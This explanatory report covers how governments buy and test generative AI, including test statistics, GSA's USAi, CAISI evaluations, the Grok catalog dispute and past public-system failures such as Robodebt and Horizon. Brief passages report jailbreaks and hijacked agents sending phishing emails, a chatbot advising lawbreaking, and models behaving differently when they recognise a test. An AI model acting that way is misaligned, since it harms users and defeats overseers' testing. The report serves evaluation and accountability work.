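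California requires a set of special provisions in generative AI contracts when a risk assessment and a consultation with the state's technology department indicate moderate or high risk, according to the state's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*. Under the California Department of Technology's *GenAI Special Provisions* (2025), the vendor must track the accuracy, relevance and bias of the model's output over time, and share the measurements and the underlying output with the state on request. The state's *Contract monitoring and evaluation of GenAI technology* also requires contract managers to check continuously for invented content, errors and bias, with help from an expert on generative AI.

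Few other public buyers demand this much evidence about model behavior. But a vendor that truthfully reports that 10% of its model's answers are wrong has met that provision, and the state would need another contract term to make the vendor fix them. California's explicit penalties are clearer for vendors that conceal their use of AI. If undisclosed AI materially affects the work, the state can treat it as a breach and terminate the contract. The California Courts' *GenAI Contract Provisions* let the courts order a contractor to stop supplying AI it hasn't reported.

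All of this depends on officials recognizing risky AI when they have it. California's agencies report their "high-risk" automated decision systems each year. They reported none in 2025 and six in 2026, including some they had failed to report the year before, according to journalist Khari Johnson's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom tried to go further in March 2026 with the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which calls procurement one of the most powerful tools governments have for shaping markets. The order gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against harmful bias, civil rights violations, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. It also requested ways to stop the state from doing business with companies that courts have found unlawfully undermined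 privacy or civil liberties. Such a rule would exclude companies for their conduct, regardless of what their models were like.

The recommendations were due in late July, but the state doesn't appear to have published them. The law firm Akin Gump notes in *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) that the order doesn't tell agencies to reconsider existing contracts. So far the order has produced no known requirements for vendors.

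The order also requires California's chief information security officer to review the label when the federal government calls a company a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds the label improper, the state will issue guidance so that its agencies can keep buying from the company. The order doesn't name Anthropic, but it came about a month after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its model, Claude. With this review, a developer that loses federal business because it limits how customers use its model could still sell to California, a large public customer.

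Since then, California has put more effort into regulating AI developers. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requested advice on independent audits inside AI laboratories and a verified "kill switch" for the most advanced models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. If California adopted them, they would bind even developers that sell nothing to the state. State buyers could also rely on an independent verifier's results instead of the vendor's own measurements.

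### Canada's impact score and the cities' shared forms

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using an automated system. This questionnaire scores the decision the system will help make, using questions about matters such as the data, the people affected and how easily someone could reverse a mistake. The resulting percentage places the system at one of four levels. The system may make decisions without a person's direct involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

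If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk, it can take 15% off its impact score. Suppose a system for sorting visa applications scores 56%, which puts it at level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 48%, which is level II, where an official no longer has to make the final decision. A department can therefore avoid one of the most important safeguards by giving good answers about others.

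The score hardly helps officials choose between vendors, because it mostly depends on what the department plans to do. Two models that sorted the same applications could get nearly the same score even if one made twice as many mistakes. The directive does affect contracts by requiring departments to keep the right to access and test a vendor's proprietary system when an audit, investigation or court case requires it.

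Cities have less bargaining power than national governments, and some have responded by agreeing on what to ask vendors. The GovAI Coalition, which San José, California, started in 2023, has hundreds of member agencies. It publishes free templates, including a factsheet in which the vendor describes its system's training data, performance and known limitations, and an agreement that a city can attach to its contract. A vendor can easily ignore one small city's questionnaire, but it has more reason to respond when many customers ask the same questions, and it only has to prepare the answers once. The factsheet is a condition of purchase only where a city refuses to buy without it, and the city still has to decide whether the vendor's answers are true and good enough.

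### Has safety ever decided a purchase?

The rules differ in where they apply and what they cover.

| Rule | Gate, score or clause? | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21 | None of these; a condition for using AI that agencies can support with clauses | Mainly the agency's use, but testing covers model behavior |
| EU AI Act | A legal condition for selling high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Both |
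| EU model clauses | Optional clause | Both |
| California's solicitation language | Gate, at officials' discretion | Disclosure of AI and the overall risk |
| California's special provisions | Clause for moderate- and high-risk AI | Model behavior |
| Canada's directive | A condition for use; testing rights need a clause | Mainly the department's use |
| GovAI Coalition templates | Gate or clause, if a city chooses | Mainly model behavior, as the vendor describes it |

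None of these rules makes safety an award criterion. Individual agencies can still give points for it, but the rules themselves give vendors no advantage for being much safer than the minimum.

Little research examines what real contracts contain. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), by the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, comes close. They sent 42 public records requests to agencies in 23 US states about six prediction programs, including tools used in policing and criminal justice. They almost never got enough information to judge how a program worked or whether it was fair. Vendors' claims of trade secrecy were one obstacle, but a bigger one was that governments often hadn't obtained or created the records. The study predates modern language models and didn't count safety clauses, so it can't show how common such clauses are today.

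The clearest example of a safety-related demand deciding a purchase is still the city IT director, interviewed by Nari Johnson, Silva and colleagues, who turned down a product because the vendor withheld performance figures. No one had yet shown that the product was unsafe.

No government is known to have ended an AI vendor's contract because a model broke a safety term, but nobody seems to have searched systematically. FedScoop found that federal agencies had paused or retired some AI uses, but it reported no canceled contracts. Its reporters were asking about compliance with the memo, though, and an agency can stop using a tool while its contract continues. Governments also have little reason to publicize such disputes. An agency may let a contract expire, or a vendor may quietly fix a fault to keep the customer, in which case the safety term would have worked without leaving a public record.

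## Can agencies test how the models they buy behave?

An agency can learn a lot about a model by trying it on the agency's own work, and OMB requires this before high-impact uses. But finding rare, serious errors takes thousands of test cases, and the results can go out of date whenever the vendor changes the model. Few agencies seem to have the staff for this. They can instead rely on the vendor's figures, which make up most of what agencies collect under OMB's neutrality memo, or on tests by a specialist government body.

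### Designing a test

A benefits office that wants an assistant to answer claimants' questions could start by listing the assistant's tasks, such as explaining deadlines and telling people which form they need. Staff would then write test cases, each with a question and the facts that a correct answer must contain. Real questions from the office's inbox, with names removed, work better than invented ones because they include spelling mistakes, missing details and false assumptions. The office also needs safety cases, such as a message from a claimant who mentions suicide or from someone who wants another person's records.

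The office should define a serious error before anyone sees the answers, because staff may otherwise be tempted to excuse failures. Here, a serious error is an answer that could cost a claimant money, reveal private data or put someone in danger.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers often ask it more than once. Repeats tell them less than new questions do, because a model that misunderstands a rule will probably get the same question wrong again. Statisticians adjust for this with a simple formula:

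Effective number of cases = total answers ÷ (1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation)

If the office asks 200 questions 10 times each, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the 2,000 answers provide only as much information as single answers to about 364 separate questions (2,000 ÷ 5.5).

Someone then has to grade the answers. At three minutes each, 2,000 answers take 100 hours, or $6,000 for staff who cost $60 an hour. A second model can grade them faster, but people still need to check a sample of its grades. If the vendor updates the model six times a year and the office repeats the full test and grades it by hand each time, grading costs $36,000 a year. That is only 4% of the price of a $900,000 product, but an agency that paid 47 cents for a chatbot may not have budgeted for it.

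### Telling a 1% error rate from 2%

If the assistant answers 100,000 questions a year, a 1% rate of serious error means 1,000 harmful answers, and a 2% rate means 2,000. A demonstration with 50 prompts can't reliably distinguish the two rates. The chance of seeing no serious errors is 0.99^50, or 61%, for the better model and 0.98^50, or 36%, for the worse one. Even a model with an error rate of almost 6% would get through 50 prompts without a serious error about one time in 20.

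If the office gives two models 50 prompts each, the worse model will do at least as well as the better one slightly more than half the time.

A larger test can separate them. The table shows how often each model would pass under a fixed rule.

| Test cases | Serious errors allowed | Chance that a 1% model passes | Chance that a 2% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 61% | 36% |
| 300 | 2 | 42% | 6% |
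| 1,000 | 12 | 79% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 28 | 97% | 3% |

If the office tests 300 cases and allows two errors, it rejects most models with a 2% error rate but also more than half of those with a 1% error rate. If it allows three errors, about 65% of the 1% models pass, but so do about 15% of the 2% models. It needs about 1,000 cases for a reasonable test and 2,000 for a good one.

Comparing two vendors' models takes more cases, because chance affects both results. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the usual approximation is:

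Cases per model = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

An agency needs about 2,300 test cases for each model to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% one, but only about 200 to tell 10% from 20%. It can therefore use a small test to identify a terrible model, but not to determine which of two good models is safer.

### GSA's testing platform

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a website where federal employees could try models from several developers before their agency bought one. According to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, each model goes through three evaluations before it appears there. The first checks for unsafe output such as hate speech, the second measures how well the model answers questions, and in the third, called red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave.

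Administrators at each agency can see GSA's results and compare models on cost, speed, usability and bias. An agency that likes a model then buys it through the normal federal marketplace. The results can reach people close to a purchase only if those people look at them or an administrator passes them on. Vendors also gain little from a good score if GSA doesn't publish it and the order depends on something else.

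The tests are general, so an agency still has to check whether a model understands the agency's own rules. It can use USAi for this too, by connecting its own software to the platform's models and running its own questions. But the platform doesn't make a model safer. Hickok points out that the government has acknowledged that USAi has no guardrails beyond those the developers provide.

USAi was free until about September 2026, when GSA began charging a platform fee plus the cost of usage (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture work, argues that the service is still worth buying because GSA does the "boring" work of acquisition and testing. He says this spares agencies months of security approvals, as well as long trials that rapid progress in AI can make pointless (FedScoop, 2026, *What do agencies get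 now that USAi isn’t free?*). His point about trials is strong, since a vendor may replace a model before a six-month trial of it ends. Still, a fee gives an agency with little money another reason to skip testing.

### Government testing institutes

The US government's main model-testing team is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recently changed its name to CAISSI, with the extra "S" for "super intelligence".

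CAISI has published several tests of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that pulled them away from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

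Those results matter to an office whose assistant reads letters from strangers. The gap on jailbreaks is large enough that a few dozen requests would reveal it. But the Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", and the models it tested are now old. The gap also varies between Chinese developers. NIST reports that in mid-2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed better at resisting hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, though it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

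These evaluations don't help much with the choice most federal buyers face. GSA's rules on foreign control already exclude most Chinese models, so an agency mainly needs to know how Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok compare.

Less of CAISI's work may now be public. In June 2026, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, says the center had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and now reported informally to a White House office. Even so, CAISI released findings on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after the reported order, and on November 24 it requested comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices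 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The British institute belongs to a network of ten members that finished its first joint guidance on evaluation in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Such guidance helps people who run tests, but a purchasing officer with no testers needs test results, preferably for the exact product on offer.

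The most direct link between CAISI and purchasing is an agreement it made with GSA in March 2026. GSA announced that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work, and that the two will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST says agencies will also get tools to measure how a model performs after they start using it.

Other projects could help buyers. NIST now grades models on test data it keeps private (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026), which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. Scale AI worked with CAISI to produce DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale also sells AI to the government, so it has an interest in which tests agencies adopt. It isn't clear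 whether any purchasing officer has yet used a CAISI result to choose between bids.

### How Grok got into the catalog

Grok's case shows what can happen when a government does test a model. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X, apparently after someone added an instruction to its system prompt not to "shy away" from certain claims. A deal with GSA reportedly fell through, and USAi opened the next month without Grok. GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence wasn't a final decision and that it applied the same "uncompromising evaluation standards" to every company.

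The White House wanted Grok back in GSA's catalog as soon as possible, according to an internal email that WIRED reported. *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, Particle.news' summary of the story, says Grok 3 and Grok 4 then appeared in the catalog through the reseller Carahsoft.

Meanwhile, GSA's AI safety team and data scientists tested both models, trying to reproduce the behavior from July, find its cause and check for systematic bias. The office of GSA's chief data officer then decided Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines, according to an official quoted in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. GSA announced the 42-cent deal that September and promised continuous monitoring. The official's account includes no scores or pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was, or whether the White House's wishes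 affected it.

More than 30 advocacy groups had already sent objections to OMB, and in October a coalition led by Public Citizen asked the office to suspend Grok's use across the government. In Tech Policy Press, the coalition argued that Grok broke the administration's rules, though the coalition's examples came largely from the public chatbot. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* mentions a third letter in February 2026.

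But some of GSA's own staff were worried too. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that a GSA team sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The team wrote that the failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", which probably means setups without added filters or protective instructions. According to Futurism's summary of the same story, GSA considered Grok too eager to please and too easy to manipulate.

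Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency had rigorously evaluated Grok, followed its procedures and decided to keep it in the catalog. Musk and xAI didn't answer the Journal. When the White House chief of staff called xAI about the concerns, the company reportedly said it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes (Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*).

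GSA was therefore selling Grok while keeping it off USAi, its own testing site, largely because of safety concerns, according to the Journal's sources. GSA officials were even told to put xAI's logo on USAi, though the site didn't offer Grok. GSA may have reasoned that it was responsible for USAi, while each agency ordering from the catalog would make its own decision. But an agency could easily assume that a model in the catalog had satisfied GSA's testers. Grok was still listed in late November 2026. The people in charge received the testers' warnings, but no rule required them to act on the warnings or share them with buyers.

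### What ordinary buyers can do

Most agencies don't have a safety team. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 13 AI purchases, including some by the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that some officials described difficulty getting data scientists and other experts to evaluate vendors' proposals. The agencies also didn't regularly collect and share lessons, so a team might have to work out a good testing requirement that another team had already developed. Thirteen purchases can't show how common these problems are, but some of the buyers were among the largest agencies in government, which should find experts more easily than small ones do.

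Staff cuts have probably made testing harder. The administration pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). The Internal Revenue Service lost about 40% of its IT staff, and GAO warned that the resulting gaps could affect the agency's plans for AI. Many of those who left would never have tested a language model, but they included the kind of people who could have written test cases, connected a model to old records or spotted odd figures from a vendor.

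Cities often have even fewer means of testing. The 19 employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed repeatedly stressed that AI had to go through the same purchasing process as everything else. That process has no natural place for a 2,000-question test, particularly where a city can't use the product until it has signed the contract. Hickok interviewed more than 20 procurement professionals from various agencies and jurisdictions, and all of them wanted independent evaluations and a way to address risks before buying. Hickok's organization campaigns for such evaluations, but the answers fit what GAO heard from federal officials.

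### Why good results can mislead

Test results apply only to the product the agency tested. A reseller or software company can add its own system prompt, filters or search tool, any of which may change the answers. If the benefits office tests a model on the developer's website and then buys it inside a case-management program, it has tested a different product from the one it bought. It should test through the same account and settings that caseworkers will use. Even then, a reseller may be unable to explain a strange result, because only the developer knows how it trained the model.

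Updates cause a similar problem. GSA has a process for approving "families" of models, which saves work but may allow a new version to be approved based on an older model's results. GSA's contract clause requires vendors to tell it when a change weakens safety, but the vendor has to notice the weakness first. A customer without such a clause may get no warning.

An agency can check an update more efficiently by asking both versions the same questions. Suppose that, out of 2,000 questions, both versions fail 10, only the old one fails another 10, and only the new one fails another 25. If the update made no real difference, the 35 questions that only one version failed should split roughly evenly between the two. Chance would produce a split as lopsided as 25 to 10 only about 2% of the time, so the agency has good reason to delay the update. It can delay only if the vendor keeps the old version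 available.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that this has become more common and makes safety testing before release less reliable. Recognizing a test won't help a model that doesn't know the deadline for a benefits appeal, but a model could refuse a dangerous request in an obvious test and comply when the request seems real. The benefits office can reduce this risk by using test questions that look like everyday work and regularly checking real conversations, though nobody can be sure that a model hasn't noticed the test.

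### Sharing the work

Agencies need many of the same tests. A model that is easy to hijack is a danger to both a tax office and a benefits office, and one skilled team can test for this on behalf of both. Suppose 50 agencies each spend $6,000 to grade 2,000 answers, for a total of $300,000. If a shared team instead ran that test once and each agency spent $900 on 300 questions about its own rules, the total would be $51,000. The small local tests couldn't distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% one, but they would expose a model that got a tenth of the local rules wrong.

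A shared team can also keep its test questions secret, follow a model through many updates and demand answers from a developer that would ignore a small city. Vendors can't play the same role because, as Hickok points out, they choose which benchmarks to report and can tune their models to do well on them.

The risk is that everyone then depends on one team's independence. Some critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings could be altered or toned down now that its staff report to the White House, while others thought the connection might bring it more attention and money. The administration's secrecy makes the critics' worry harder to dismiss. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it has refused to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework for AI companies, despite an earlier agreement with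 the nonprofit that sued for them.

Publishing results would make it easier for outsiders to catch a distorted test and give cities information they can't get from USAi. The US government's road safety agency already crash-tests cars and publishes the results. GSA could list each model's test results next to its price.

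## Why did failing public automated systems stay in use for years?

An agency that couldn't properly test a system before buying it can still stop using it when it goes wrong. In some of the best-documented failures, agencies took years to stop. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch tax office and Michigan's MiDAS software wrongly accused people of taking benefits they weren't owed. Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, showed false shortfalls in local postmasters' accounts. None of the four used a language model, but courts, auditors and public inquiries have since examined what officials knew and when.

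### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Tax records gave only annual income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that, from 2015, the Department of Human Services spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that the reported income was right, and demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't.

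Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no earnings. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
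| Income per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The woman owes nothing, but the department asks for A$5,850. She has to find old payslips to defend herself, and the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end Robodebt, had similarly worked full time for six months and then claimed a student benefit.

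Averaging works only for people who earn about the same amount all year, and few claimants do. An analysis on the blog Austaxpolicy found that, among people with earnings, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and less than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income across the year.

Officials had good reason to know this before the scheme began. In November 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging didn't comply with the law, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) adds that, also in 2014, Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from those calculated by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, but averaging was a poor basis for a legal demand when it nearly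 always gave a different answer.

The same summary describes how officials dealt with this warning and later ones:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Government lawyers advise against averaging | Officials leave averaging out of the proposal they send to a cabinet committee |
| January 2017 | A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, emails the head of Human Services | The head doesn't engage with Taylor's concerns |
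| March 2017 | A tribunal finds averaging unlawful in one person's case | The department doesn't appeal and keeps averaging |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asks about the legal basis | Officials mislead the Ombudsman, whose report then helps ministers defend the scheme |
| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC drafts a report describing the scheme's deficiencies | The department never takes delivery |
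| August 2018 | An outside law firm sends draft legal advice | Social Services pays the bill but never has the advice finalized |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, finds averaging unlawful | The minister hears five weeks later and ends debts based only on averaging on November 19 |

By then the government had raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in invalid debts against about 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of them had repaid almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee report. Some people who had received debt notices died by suicide, and the mothers of two of them, both young men, gave evidence to the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme.

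The scheme also cost more than it saved. The government had budgeted for A$4.77 billion in savings, but the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up. Redress comes to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent. That includes A$1.76 billion in debts that the government canceled or refunded, A$112 million in earlier damages and a new payment of A$475 million, which a court approved in June 2026. Because people had repaid only about A$752 million of those debts, the cash they receive will be closer to A$1.3 billion.

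No software company could lose business over Robodebt, because the department's own staff developed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It didn't refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions couldn't be used as evidence in a criminal court.

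### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office, which pays parents an allowance toward childcare, wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud. Between 2004 and 2019 it stopped parents' payments and reclaimed everything they had received, sometimes over a minor mistake, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove paying €200 of the family's own share of the childcare costs could have to repay all of it. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

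The Dutch tax office's algorithm for finding cheats can't explain all the harm to parents with child benefit, although NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) blames it. The office introduced this risk-scoring model only in 2013, nine years after the harm began. The model helped choose whom to investigate. Officials and judges then applied the all-or-nothing repayment rule, and officials singled out families with dual nationality or a migrant background.

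In March 2017 one of the tax office's legal advisers wrote that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman publicly criticized the office that August, and reporting by the broadcaster RTL turned the affair into a scandal in 2018. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule, which it had upheld for years. A parliamentary committee found in 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part in the affair, according to DutchNews' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The cabinet resigned a month later.

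By October 2024, the government had recognized almost 38,000 people as affected by the scandal, according to NL Times' *childcare benefits scandal* news page. That total may be far too high. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) reported a newspaper's finding that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims. At €30,000 or more each, those payments would total at least €600 million. Compensation could cost €14 billion, according to a DutchNews headline.

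### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS to decide fraud cases. The state was short of money. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) notes that unemployment had peaked above 15% and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010.

MiDAS compared claims with employers' records. It sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over three months, much as Robodebt did with annual income. When the figures didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and a missing or unsatisfactory reply could lead to an automatic finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, so it often accused people who had long since stopped checking their agency accounts.

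Three error rates have been reported for Michigan's unemployment fraud findings. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that findings no human had reviewed were wrong 93% of the time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal. People with a strong case were probably more likely to appeal, however. The best overall figure is 85%, the share of accusations the agency reversed when it later reviewed all 62,784 cases, involving 49,910 people, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

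The automatic accusations ended in August 2015, four months after unemployed workers and a union sued in federal court. Compensation took much longer. The agency announced refunds of $20.8 million in 2017, and a judge gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024. About 8,100 people were eligible for that settlement, according to the AI Incident Database, so the average share would be roughly $2,500 before legal fees.

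The suppliers paid very little. The software company FAST and the consultancy CSG settled with four claimants for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Michigan had spent about $50 million on the system, MiDAS, and FAST still sells tax and unemployment software to other states. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that even after the scandal, the agency was still using MiDAS's rules to help close fraud investigations between 2020 and 2022.

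### Horizon

Horizon, built by Fujitsu, recorded sales and cash in British post offices from about 1999. Most branches belonged to independent postmasters, whose contracts made them responsible for shortfalls. If the software recorded one £1,000 cash deposit twice, the till would appear £1,000 short, and the postmaster would have to replace money that had never existed. Some postmasters went bankrupt, and more than 900 were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office brought most of those prosecutions itself.

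In 2003 an independent computer expert examined one postmistress's dispute and concluded that the Post Office's Horizon system was defective. The Post Office settled the case and kept using Horizon. Several postmasters told their stories in the trade press in 2009. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) found that some employees at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that bugs could produce illusory gains and losses.

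The Post Office stopped prosecuting postmasters over Horizon shortfalls around 2015 but kept insisting that the system was reliable. In December 2019 the High Court ruled against the Post Office in a case brought by 555 postmasters. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds of convictions. By March 31, 2026, more than 12,000 claimants had received about £1.52 billion in redress, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 March 2026* (2026).

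Fujitsu hadn't contributed to that redress by March 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026), a summary of a report by members of Parliament. The company promised in 2024 to pause its bids for new government customers. But in January 2026 a parliamentary committee wrote to Fujitsu about a new public contract and extensions to existing ones, according to a list of letters on UK Parliament's *Post Office Horizon scandal* page. When the inquiry published its first volume, post offices still used a version of Horizon.

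### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023, using Microsoft's cloud AI service. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), an official who promoted it mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had given a passenger wrong information about refunds, which led to a legal dispute for the airline. The official then said, "That can't happen to government."

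In March 2024 two news outlets, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that New York City's chatbot advised people to break the law. For example, it told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who use housing vouchers, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*. Mayor Eric Adams said staff had to fix the problems but left the chatbot online. The city added a more prominent warning, which told users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal advice, according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Double-checking the answers meant looking up the rules, which the chatbot was supposed to save people from doing.

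Almost two years later, the chatbot still appeared "unable to provide accurate or consistent information", according to an audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026). Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, then decided to shut it down. He mainly cited the budget, since the chatbot had cost about half a million dollars. At the end of January the city had no date for removing it, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), though VICE later described it as gone.

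Unlike the four older systems, the chatbot was optional. A shop owner who distrusted it could look up the rules or ask a lawyer. But those most at risk were the workers and tenants of people who believed it, and they might never have known a chatbot was involved. Nobody seems to have counted how many people acted on its advice.

In another Australian case, the buyer reacted faster. In 2025 Deloitte admitted using a language model on a report for the employment department, after an academic noticed references to works that didn't exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. About two months after the errors became public, Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its A$440,000 fee. The decision was easy for the department because anyone could check the references and the mistakes embarrassed the supplier more than the buyer.

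### How long each system lasted

| System | Harm or use began | First documented warning | Stopped | Time from warning to stop | Who forced the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2014 | November 2019 | 5 years | People who sued, then the government's own lawyers |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2004 | March 2017 | October 2019 | 2 years 7 months | Journalists, members of parliament and a court |
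| MiDAS's automatic accusations | October 2013 | April 2015 | August 2015 | 4 months | The agency, while workers were suing it |
| Horizon | About 1999 | 2003 | December 2019 (court ruling; a version stayed in use) | About 16 years | Postmasters who sued |
| New York's chatbot | October 2023 | March 2024 | Early 2026 | About 22 months | A new mayor |

| System | Known error rate | People affected | Redress | Supplier's later public contracts |
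|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual ones | About 433,000 | About A$2.4 billion, including canceled debts | None to lose, since the department developed it |
| Dutch childcare benefits | No overall figure | Almost 38,000 recognized, a disputed total | Possibly €14 billion | None to lose, since the tax office ran it |
| MiDAS | 85% of accusations reversed | 49,910 accused | About $41 million | FAST still supplies other states |
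| Horizon | No overall figure | Over 12,000 paid | £1.52 billion so far | Fujitsu has kept public work |
| New York's chatbot | No overall figure | Unknown | None known | Unclear |

The delays between the first known warning and the end of each practice aren't strictly comparable. The Royal Commission found a warning that predated Robodebt because it could read years of internal emails. Nobody has examined Michigan's records as closely, and the delay there could prove considerably longer than four months if an earlier complaint turned up. Still, MiDAS shows that an agency can stop a harmful practice fairly quickly once it faces a lawsuit, even if compensation takes years.

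### Why the usual pressures failed

The people these systems harmed had little of the influence that ordinary customers have. They hadn't chosen the software or the agency, and they couldn't protect themselves by leaving. Agencies used Robodebt and MiDAS to demand repayment of benefits from years earlier, even from people who had since found jobs and no longer dealt with the agency. A postmaster could quit, but the Post Office could still pursue the supposed debt.

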